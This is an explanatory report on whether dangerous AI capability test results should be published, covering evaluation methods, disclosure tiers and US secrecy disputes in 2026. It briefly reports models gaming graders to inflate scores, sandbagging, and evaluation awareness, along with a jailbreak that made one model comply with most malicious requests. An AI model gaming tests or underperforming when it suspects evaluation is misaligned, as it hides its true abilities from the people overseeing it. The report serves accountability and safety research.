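# The public accountability case for publishing dangerous AI capability findings in full

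## What a dangerous capability finding contains and what publishing it in full means

A dangerous capability finding is a test result about whether, and how well, an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, together with the evidence for that result. Testers worry most about models attacking computer systems and helping people make chemical or biological weapons. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that run their own. Both the companies and the institutes publish only part of what they find.

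The public accountability case for publishing dangerous capability findings in full is that keeping them secret does more harm than defenders of secrecy allow. If only a developer and a few officials know what a model can do, legislators cannot judge whether the officials acted well, researchers cannot catch a bad test, and citizens have to take a regulator's assurances on faith. The main reply is that some findings are themselves dangerous, since a precise account of how a model helped a would-be attacker is useful to attackers. In the United States the dispute became practical in 2026, when the government's testing centre was told to stop publishing and officials withheld the rules under which they review models.

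People in this debate can easily misunderstand each other, because "publish the finding" could mean anything from a one-line verdict to the complete set of questions and answers. It is consistent to support publishing the score while keeping the test questions secret.

### How a test runs

Testers begin by describing a threat, including who might do harm, how, and what they would need from a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting such tests, gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000, whose main obstacle is laboratory technique. For that threat, a tester would measure whether the model gives expert advice on technique in a form that a novice could use. A well-funded state programme trying to design something new would call for a different test, and a model could do badly on one test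 and well on the other.

The next part of a finding is the tasks, for which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods. Automated tests give the model a fixed set of questions or exercises and grade the answers by machine. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful help out of the model. Human uplift trials measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley ran such a trial in March 2026. One group of novices worked on biosecurity knowledge tasks with access to several AI models, while a similar group had only ordinary internet search. The result was the difference between the two groups.

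None of these methods measures the threat itself. Automated tests are the cheapest and the furthest from it, and testers who automate their grading tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score, a risk that government evaluators acknowledge in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). (NAAIMES is a network of public testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union.)

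The tester then has to draw out the best performance the model is capable of, which is called elicitation. Models now work through long tasks inside a "harness", the surrounding software that gives them tools, memory and second attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a British government test of hacking ability in which testers raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing when the budget ran out. A score from that kind of test is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and anyone who reads it as the maximum will underestimate the model.

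A model's score can be too high if it earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In a case OpenAI cites, METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. After METR's reviewers read through the successes and threw out those the model had achieved by gaming the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores can also be too low. Models sometimes refuse the task, and testers worry about sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it has recognised a test. When Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5, the model answered correctly throughout, but its written reasoning contained signs that it suspected an evaluation in 52% of the samples.

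A score means little without a threshold, a level of ability that the developer or government has decided to treat as serious. OpenAI's highest threshold is "Critical". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at that level for cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and exploit them without a human directing each step.

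Getting from a score to such a verdict takes judgement, and the evidence is often stronger in one direction than the other. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% on so easy a test almost certainly lacks expert skill, but passing shows little, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding real laboratory work. They also want testers to disclose whether they fixed the threshold before or after seeing the results, since a threshold set afterwards can be chosen to produce a particular verdict.

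Finally, testers can run the model with or without its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A test without safeguards measures what an attacker could get by stealing the model or stripping its protections, while a test with them measures what an ordinary customer could get. The results can differ enormously. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cyber work and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. This is good evidence of how well the classifiers work, but almost no evidence of what Fable 5 could do without them.

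### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Developers do most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a typical process in which an internal team assesses what the model can do and then how well its safeguards work. In this process, outside testers supplement either stage where the company thinks it appropriate.

Some of those outsiders are contracted evaluators. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters. It accepts payment for some engagements, but never payment that depends on the result. Outsiders usually work under tighter constraints than a company's own staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get restricted access to the model, little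 technical information and days for testing when they would want weeks. Testers who are rushed are more likely to miss an ability that the model has. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Governments are the other main group. UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and tests AI models for abilities that include cyber, chemical and biological ones (NIST, 2026).

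Who sees the test results depends mostly on who owns the model. The developer sees its own results in full and normally receives what outside testers found. Evaluators and institutes see their own results. Everyone else relies on the model report (or "system card") that a developer issues with a new model, and on whatever outside testers choose, or are allowed, to release. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it passes on outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is possible and what is relevant.

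Governments have published selectively too. A 2024 UK AISI assessment reported results for four leading models without naming them. UK AISI had two years of results by the time it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of how models' abilities were changing over time.

### The parts of a finding

A finding has seven parts, and each can go to a different audience. Full disclosure means publishing a test's verdict, scores, methods, limits and supporting evidence, leaving out at most the content that would itself enable harm. Total disclosure means publishing everything, including test items and harmful model outputs.

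| Part | What it consists of | Under full disclosure | Under total disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Who tested which model, when, and for what danger | Public | Public |
| Verdict | Whether the model crossed a threshold | Public | Public |
| Scores | Results with their uncertainty, with and without safeguards | Public | Public |
| Method | Type of task, elicitation, budget, grading, human comparison | Public, minus techniques that would help an attacker | Public |
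| Limits and conflicts of interest | What the test could have missed, what access testers had, who paid | Public | Public |
| Test items | The questions or exercises, with their answers | A few harmless or redacted examples | Public |
| Harmful outputs | What the model produced when it succeeded | A general description | Public |

Vetted disclosure means giving all or part of a finding only to approved recipients, such as legislators, officials or contracted evaluators. It combines easily with the other two. For example, a developer can give a government institute the test items in confidence and publish the rest.

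For accountability, full disclosure also has to come at about the time that a company or government acts on the finding. A legislator who reads it a year after the model's release can assign blame but can no longer influence the release. Hazardous details can wait until someone has fixed the weakness they reveal.

What full disclosure includes is clear for most rows of the table, but less so for method. If a tester used an unusual trick to get a model's best performance, the trick is part of the method, but publishing it may also show others how to get the same dangerous performance. Test items are a lesser difficulty. Many are harmless, and testers keep them private only because later models might train on them and spoil the test, which is a reason to protect the measurement rather than the public.

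### One result at each level of disclosure

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a document from Canada's industry department (ISED). A model completes 83 of 100 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Suppose that the tasks stand in for some harmful skill and, as an addition to the Canadian example, that the tester decided beforehand to treat a score of 80 or more as crossing a threshold.

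If the tester publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell this model from one that passed comfortably or one that nobody tested.

If the tester announces only that a test took place, outsiders can ask for the result. The announcement gives them no reason to think the model is safe, though a careless reader may well read it as a sign of safety.

The verdict, "threshold crossed", is the first part of a finding that the public can use to hold a developer to account. If the developer has promised extra protection for any model over the threshold, anyone can ask whether it kept the promise. But the verdict is the same whether the model scored 80 or 100, and a badly designed test can produce it too. Public reporting has sometimes stopped at about this level. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's disclosure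 on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for its Llama 3.1 model was a single sentence, which said in effect that the company had detected no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". The sentence didn't specify whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off.

Now add the scores. The figure of 83 by itself looks like a clear pass over the line at 80. The interval changes the picture. A tester wants to know how the model would do on all tasks of this kind, and 100 of them are only a sample. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson score interval, where p is the observed success rate, n the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

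(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.83 and n = 100, this comes to about 0.818 ± 0.073, which gives the Canadian range of 74% to 89%. That range includes the 80% threshold. Even if the model's true success rate were 83%, it would score below 80% on about one in six new sets of 100 similar tasks, and the tester would then have announced the opposite verdict. Quadrupling the number of tasks narrows the range only to about 79% to 86%.

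The same arithmetic limits comparisons between models. ISED adds a second model that scores 87, with an interval from about 79% to 92%. That overlaps heavily with the first model's interval, so a headline calling the second model more dangerous would have little support.

A reader who has only the scores cannot tell how good they are. Human experts might get 95 on these tasks, or 40, and blind guessing would earn 25 if the questions were multiple choice with four options. The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks, so the model's real ability could be well above 89% if the tester used a poor harness or a small budget. To settle such points, a reader also needs the method, the limits of the test and the tester's conflicts of interest, which complete full disclosure. An outside specialist can then say whether 83 is a lower bound or a fair estimate, argue that the tasks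 misrepresent the threat, and notice that the tester depends on the developer for its income. The specialist still cannot regrade the 83 successes or rerun the identical test.

Publishing everything would allow both, but it would also give the answers to anyone who wanted them and could let developers train future models on the tasks. In this example, the extra benefit is that readers could check the grading, which an independent expert with confidential access could do almost as well.

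If disclosure is only to vetted recipients, an official or legislator who receives all seven parts may understand the result better than any reader of a public report, but the public can draw conclusions only from what that person is free and willing to say. If officials received the 83 and did nothing, nobody outside could ask why.

### Where four published positions draw the line

Testing institutes have no settled rule on what evaluators should share. UK AISI described this as an open question in a February 2026 account of discussions in the international network. Four documents give fairly specific answers, though none calls for total disclosure.

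The Canadian institute comes nearest to full disclosure as defined above. Its default is to maximise transparency, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the institute's post as "a case for maximum transparency". The institute recommends that evaluators publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the caveats (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. They should hold back datasets with safety-critical content, insights from adversarial testing that would help a malicious user, and test sets that future models might learn from. When they withhold a dataset, they should still describe how they built and checked it, and may offer synthetic examples. They can share more detail with trusted bodies and the developer.

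The weak spot is the wording on adversarial tests. ISED would have evaluators withhold from the public every feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that "could assist malicious actors". The word "could" is broad enough to let a nervous official withhold a great deal.

The AI industry's own scheme starts from the opposite presumption. Under Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will do no harm. The public tier is still fairly generous, with the research question, the general method, the profile of human participants, an example task, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers would also get the fully specified threat, the detailed method and the detailed interpretation of results. A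 private tier, for those directly responsible for the model's safety, holds specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets. A vulnerability might move to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. No tier includes conflicts of interest, which is surprising because the companies that drew up the scheme test their own products.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted elicitation techniques in the public tier, but it found no consensus and put them in the trusted tier. Without knowing which techniques were used, an outsider has a hard time telling whether a low score reflects the model's limited capability or inadequate testing.

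The most important feature of the tiers is that many entries, including the key findings, can move between them depending on the result. Some of the experts behind the scheme want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and release little beyond an overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, since a dangerous result contains more that could be misused. But it weakens accountability, because the public would get the least evidence when it most needs to know what officials and companies are doing. It also wouldn't hide much, since a sudden drop in detail would itself suggest a dangerous result.

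Bowen and colleagues care more about which results exist than about who reads them. They want every developer to report tests from before and after it applies safeguards, and they show why with four models from 2024. They estimated dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and measured willingness to help with 39 more realistic requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with half of the requests, while OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with only 10% to 15%. Those three look alike on safeguards alone, but their knowledge scores differ. Both OpenAI models scored 70% to 75%, compared with 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. If a thief stole o1 and removed its safeguards, the loss would therefore be more serious than its low compliance rate suggests.

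Thirty-nine requests is a small sample, and the paper warns against treating the figures as definitive. The conclusions also depend on where the limit is set. GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release if the limit on the knowledge test were 60%, but all four models might be fit to release if it were 80%. A reader who learned only the verdict would not know how much it depended on the choice of limit.

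Bowen and colleagues ask for surprisingly little to be made public. Where security concerns rule out more, they would accept a statement of only whether the model crossed each threshold. Detailed methods and results would go in confidence to government institutes, which would write public summaries. In this report's terms, this is vetted disclosure with a public verdict. It works only as long as the institutes are free to publish.

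The newest of the four comes from Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), whose *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* covers evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's and examine internal monitoring and security as well as the models. Their scale of public reporting would suit any test. The lowest level is no public report. The next is a statement that the review occurred, which they warn could create a false sense of security. A summary report adds the scope, main findings, limitations and recommendations. A detailed report adds the methods, the specific findings and the evidence for them. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, and would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

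Charnock and colleagues also show how far practice has fallen short of that. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they published their methods and evidence in some detail, but the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. A wider METR report on several developers left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Unmarked omissions make the evidence look complete, so readers can't allow for the gaps.

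The STREAM checklist offers a practical answer to part of this problem. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of results. A reviewer gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The developer can black out the dangerous words in a hazardous test item and leave enough to show how hard the question is. If it has to omit other sensitive details, it loses no points as long as it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement about them in the report. The public then knows that someone other than the developer has seen the omitted details.

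STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a poor test clearly. Its first version also covers only benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks. The disclosures that OpenAI proposed in May 2026 for models that carry out long tasks with tools go further on some points. They include the harness, the number of attempts, the cost and the checks for gamed scores, but are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". SecureBio's commitment is firmer. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not use redaction to conceal a bad result, and SecureBio states whether any redacted material affects its conclusions.

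## Secret results, secret rules and secret tests: the United States in 2026

Bowen and colleagues would let a government institute keep the details of a dangerous result confidential as long as it told the public the verdict. In June 2026, according to press reports, the administration told the American institute, CAISI, to stop publishing its findings, which would rule out publishing even the verdict. Over the summer, officials also withheld the rules they use to review new models, and they used a legal power against one developer without disclosing why. The objection to secrecy is much stronger against some of these actions than others, though critics tend to object to them all together.

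### What a government can hide

A government that tests AI models can hide a result, such as how often a model broke into a protected network. It can hide a rule, meaning the score that counts as dangerous, the official who decides, and what then happens to the developer. It can also hide that it ran a test, or that it claims the power to act on what a test finds.

The damage to accountability depends partly on whether outsiders know that something is missing. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the American legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret shallow when people know that the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what, and deep when a small group of officials hides even the secret's existence from everyone else. The names of CIA agents are a shallow secret, because Americans know that the agents exist and that the CIA will not name them. The wartime atomic bomb programme was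 about as deep as a secret of that size can be, and Harry Truman learned what it was building only after he became president.

Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of it, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. A secret that 500 people share is deeper if they all work for one agency than if some of them are judges or members of Congress. Outsiders can challenge a shallow secret by asking questions in Congress, requesting documents or suing, but they can do nothing about a deep one until somebody leaks it.

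Hidden rules raise a further problem, which lawyers call "secret law". Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), held that a system of unpublished rules hardly counts as law. Later writers on national security have argued that a government has less excuse for hiding its rules than for hiding facts. A fact usually bears on one operation, whereas a rule governs every case it covers, including ones nobody has foreseen. People who can't read a rule can't adapt to it or complain that an official has misapplied it, and legislators can't amend it. Publishing a rule also tends to do less harm. A listening post is useless once its target knows where it is, but the conditions under which a judge may approve a wiretap work just as well when they are public.

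In the best-known American example, the court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance agreed in secret in 2006 that a statute on collecting "relevant" records let the government collect the phone records of nearly everyone. The public could read that interpretation only after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. About two years later a federal appeals court rejected it and Congress voted to end the programme.

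The argument's weakest step concerns the harm from disclosure, because publishing some rules helps people evade them. The US tax authority keeps its formula for selecting tax returns to audit secret, since publishing it would show people how to cheat without attracting attention. Publishing a threshold for dangerous AI models could create the same problem.

### A classified benchmark

Before June 2026 CAISI published some of its results, most prominently evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In the first, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. The American models it tested for comparison complied with 8%. Some websites say CAISI published more than 40 evaluations, but that figure appears to count the tests it had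 completed. If so, most of its results were secret before anyone told it to stop publishing.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

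The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could use it to ask whether a model still in development was covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. Trump also wrote into the order that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

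Everyone who reads the order knows that the government is testing models for cyber capabilities and that a threshold exists. The tests are therefore a shallow secret, and officials deliberately made them one. People disagree about whether the threshold itself is secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats it as classified along with the tests. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for the documents, argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that only the benchmarking method is classified. The order's wording allows either reading because "classified" comes before the benchmarking process, and the threshold appears later in the same clause. The distinction matters because the threshold is a rule, while the tests are mostly facts about how the government measures things.

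The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Congress therefore had to wait for the agencies to define this central term. This part of the order also contains nothing about biological or chemical abilities. Even if a classified cyber benchmark is justified, the order gives no reason to make CAISI's findings on other dangers secret too.

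### CAISI goes quiet

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited that article when he wrote to the administration about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. The government has not published the instruction. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* says that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave it for national security reasons. Value the Markets is an investment site and a weak source for that claim, but the halt itself is well attested. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

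Without a leak, this could have stayed secret for some time. A testing centre with no fixed publishing schedule can publish nothing for months before outsiders can be sure that anything has changed. They also can't tell why. CAISSI may have run fewer tests since June, found nothing alarming, or found something very alarming. If it doesn't name the models it has tested, nobody outside can ask about a particular result.

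The centre was meanwhile losing what independence it had. Its first director of 2026 lasted days and its second a few months, after which the head of its parent institute, NIST, became acting director. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) passed on a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. While the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

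The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. The comparison works for verdicts and scores but not for some of the supporting evidence, because a transcript of a successful attack may well help an attacker, whereas crash data doesn't help anyone crash a car.

### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees inside the United States. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned both models off worldwide. These details come from the fullest official account, a letter by five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff,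 2026). Protect Democracy adds that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days. From 26 June Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, but without any public order.

The hidden result was apparently modest. The senators write that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A working jailbreak is evidence about a model's safeguards, and by itself reveals little about how dangerous the model's capabilities are. The public still does not know what the jailbreak allowed, how reliably it worked, or whether other companies' models had the same weakness. The last question matters because testers can find some jailbreak for most models. If the department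 had published the verdict and a general description once the weakness was fixed, outsiders could have judged whether a worldwide shutdown was a reasonable response.

The public could not see the rule either. The senators asked how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. No public document contained an answer, and quite possibly no private one did either. The senators call the administration's approach "ad hoc". If officials were improvising, there was no secret rule to publish, and the remedy would be to write one and then disclose it.

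The power itself is the closest thing in this record to a deep secret. Export-control law is public, but the department had not previously used it for anything comparable, according to Protect Democracy, and the senators describe the authority as infrequently used. Before 12 June, few outsiders had reason to ask on what terms the government might switch off a commercial AI model. Several parties have asked since, including the company Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June.

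### A framework for invited companies

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not release the text. The order had not designated the framework as classified, and Axios noted that policymakers expected to see details. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day staff went through the framework with invited companies. According to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the administration did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies.

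Those companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Some of the contents leaked. As Protect Democracy summarises the press reports, the framework applies only to closed models (those not released for download) with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and it apparently defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several agencies take part in the 30-day review, during which the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs all access to it and restricts access by the company's own employees.

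In Pozen's terms, the framework is a shallow secret, because the public knows it exists. A fair number of people have also seen the text, but the only ones outside government are companies with a commercial interest in how the framework works. State legislators and the companies' smaller competitors have not seen it. Officials therefore need to explain why the companies under review should see the document and the people who might check the reviewers should not. A rule against showing it to anyone outside government would exclude the companies too.

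It is harder to say whether the framework amounts to secret *law*, because on paper it binds nobody. When Trump signed the order, the White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", arguing that such overreach would chill speech and innovation (quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). If a company can decline the review and release its model anyway, the terms of the review look more like a contract than a statute, and governments often keep contracts partly confidential.

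Companies deciding whether to volunteer in August had just watched the Commerce Department shut down two models at 90 minutes' notice, and would reasonably wonder what might happen if they refused. In one of their questions, the senators asked about changes to models that officials request, formally or informally, while presenting an export control or other penalty as the alternative. If that happens, the framework works as a rule, whatever its title. The public record does not show that any company joined under threat, and companies also have ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as government customers and early warning of weaknesses. Protect Democracy's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime", quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but proving or disproving it would take the text of the framework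 and some account of what officials told the companies.

### What senators and advocacy groups asked for

Senator Budd, a member of the president's own party, made the earliest of the main objections, which had little to do with democracy. In his letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He supported the administration's security aims, but argued that open findings help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Someone who accepts only this argument could be content for CAISI to publish unflattering results about foreign models and nothing about American ones.

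The five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote on 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know the standards for restricting a model, the legal authorities, the officials responsible, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could contest a decision. They did not ask for any test results. They seem to have accepted that officials may keep sensitive findings in a classified annex, but insisted that the rules be public.

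They too argued from competition. If a government can withdraw a leading American model without notice and for unpublished reasons, customers and allies may decide that a Chinese model is safer to build on. They cited as evidence that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. A share price can double for many reasons, so this is suggestive at best, but the general point about planning does not depend on it.

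On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but said the administration had a duty to disclose the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They worried that a framework known only to the largest AI companies would help entrench them. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own rules for frontier AI without seeing the administration's. Semafor reported that pressure to publish had grown since the preview for companies, particularly after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI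 models. CBS News confirmed the next day that the White House had still not released the framework.

### The freedom of information case

Protect Democracy tried to get the documents through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. On 7 August it requested the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of participating companies from Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that had issued the June directive. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration had launched in July for agencies and AI companies to cooperate in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

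Its lawyers had to show urgency, and their reasons show why late disclosure can be nearly useless. A judgment a year later could not help with the decisions then under way. New models were already going through the review. California legislators faced end-of-session votes on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. GOLD EAGLE depends on a law that protects companies when they share cybersecurity information. That law was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress was debating whether to renew it.

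The government responded quickly at first, releasing 132 pages from Kratsios's office in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes page after page of grey redactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, could learn little more from the pages than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then narrowed the request, and on 30 October the government refused to release the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says it did so despite what the article calls an agreement struck in September. That agreement appears to have concerned which records to look for and when to respond, so the refusal did not necessarily break it.

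The refusal came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each record an agency is withholding and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The index covers 30 records and 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a little-known site's summary of the index.

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
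| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal advice and privilege) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners cleared for early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

Even a refusal in this form reveals something about what is being withheld. Outsiders now know that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were clearing partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before it was finished. The government identified only one record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a draft written before Trump signed the order. The index lists no document described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, so either none exists or the search did not find it.

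Courts routinely let presidents keep drafts and legal advice private, so the draft order is probably safe from disclosure. The case for withholding the framework is more doubtful. Exemption 1 protects only records that officials have properly classified, and in August a White House official had spoken as if the framework was unclassified, so a judge would want to know who classified it and when. The Exemption 3 claim relies on a 2015 law that protects cybersecurity information companies share with the government, but the government shared the framework with companies.

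Exemption 5 has problems too. Its privilege for deliberations covers advice that comes before a decision, and since 1975 the Supreme Court has refused to let agencies use it to hide the "working law" they apply. That makes it hard to apply to the framework, which the White House had called complete. The privilege for presidential communications fits better, since courts have let it cover final documents, but officials had already gone through the framework with outside companies, which may weaken the claim. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these points, and the framework was still unpublished.

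### How far the official reasons go

The administration has only partly explained its reasons. In its October letter it argued that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", and that it had derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. It did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. A fair assessment therefore has to supply some of the reasoning officials could offer.

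There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. To test whether a model can break into well-defended systems, the NSA would probably use weaknesses and techniques that it has not made public. Publishing the tasks would reveal these and let developers train on the tasks. The names of trusted partners also deserve some protection, because thieves could use a list of organisations that hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities to decide where to steal it. Neither reason justifies hiding the criteria officials use to choose partners, and a company they reject can hardly object to its exclusion without knowing the criteria.

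The arguments for and against publishing the threshold are more evenly balanced. A developer that knew the exact threshold might hold a model's measured performance just below it to avoid review, which is the tax authority's worry about its audit formula. But the order lets officials share the assessments with developers, so hiding the threshold from everyone else does little to prevent this. A better argument for secrecy is that foreign governments might learn from a precise cyber threshold what level of attack the United States believes it cannot withstand. That would justify publishing the threshold in general terms, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" level, and keeping the exact scores classified. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the order's voluntary approach, told PBS he was concerned that the process for choosing which models officials would examine was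 vague.

Secrecy is hardest to defend for the framework's text. Its outline is in the order, much of the rest has leaked, and the companies that might exploit any loopholes have already seen it. Some passages on how the government stores a model may need redaction. But the government says it cannot reasonably separate and release any part of the seven pages, which is hard to believe because the document must at least partly restate a public order.

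Some of CAISI's findings could help attackers, and even its reports on DeepSeek showed a Chinese company what to fix. Those are reasons to withhold details, or occasionally a whole report, after reviewing the contents. CAISI's blanket halt on publication withholds findings that a model is harmless along with instructions for an attack.

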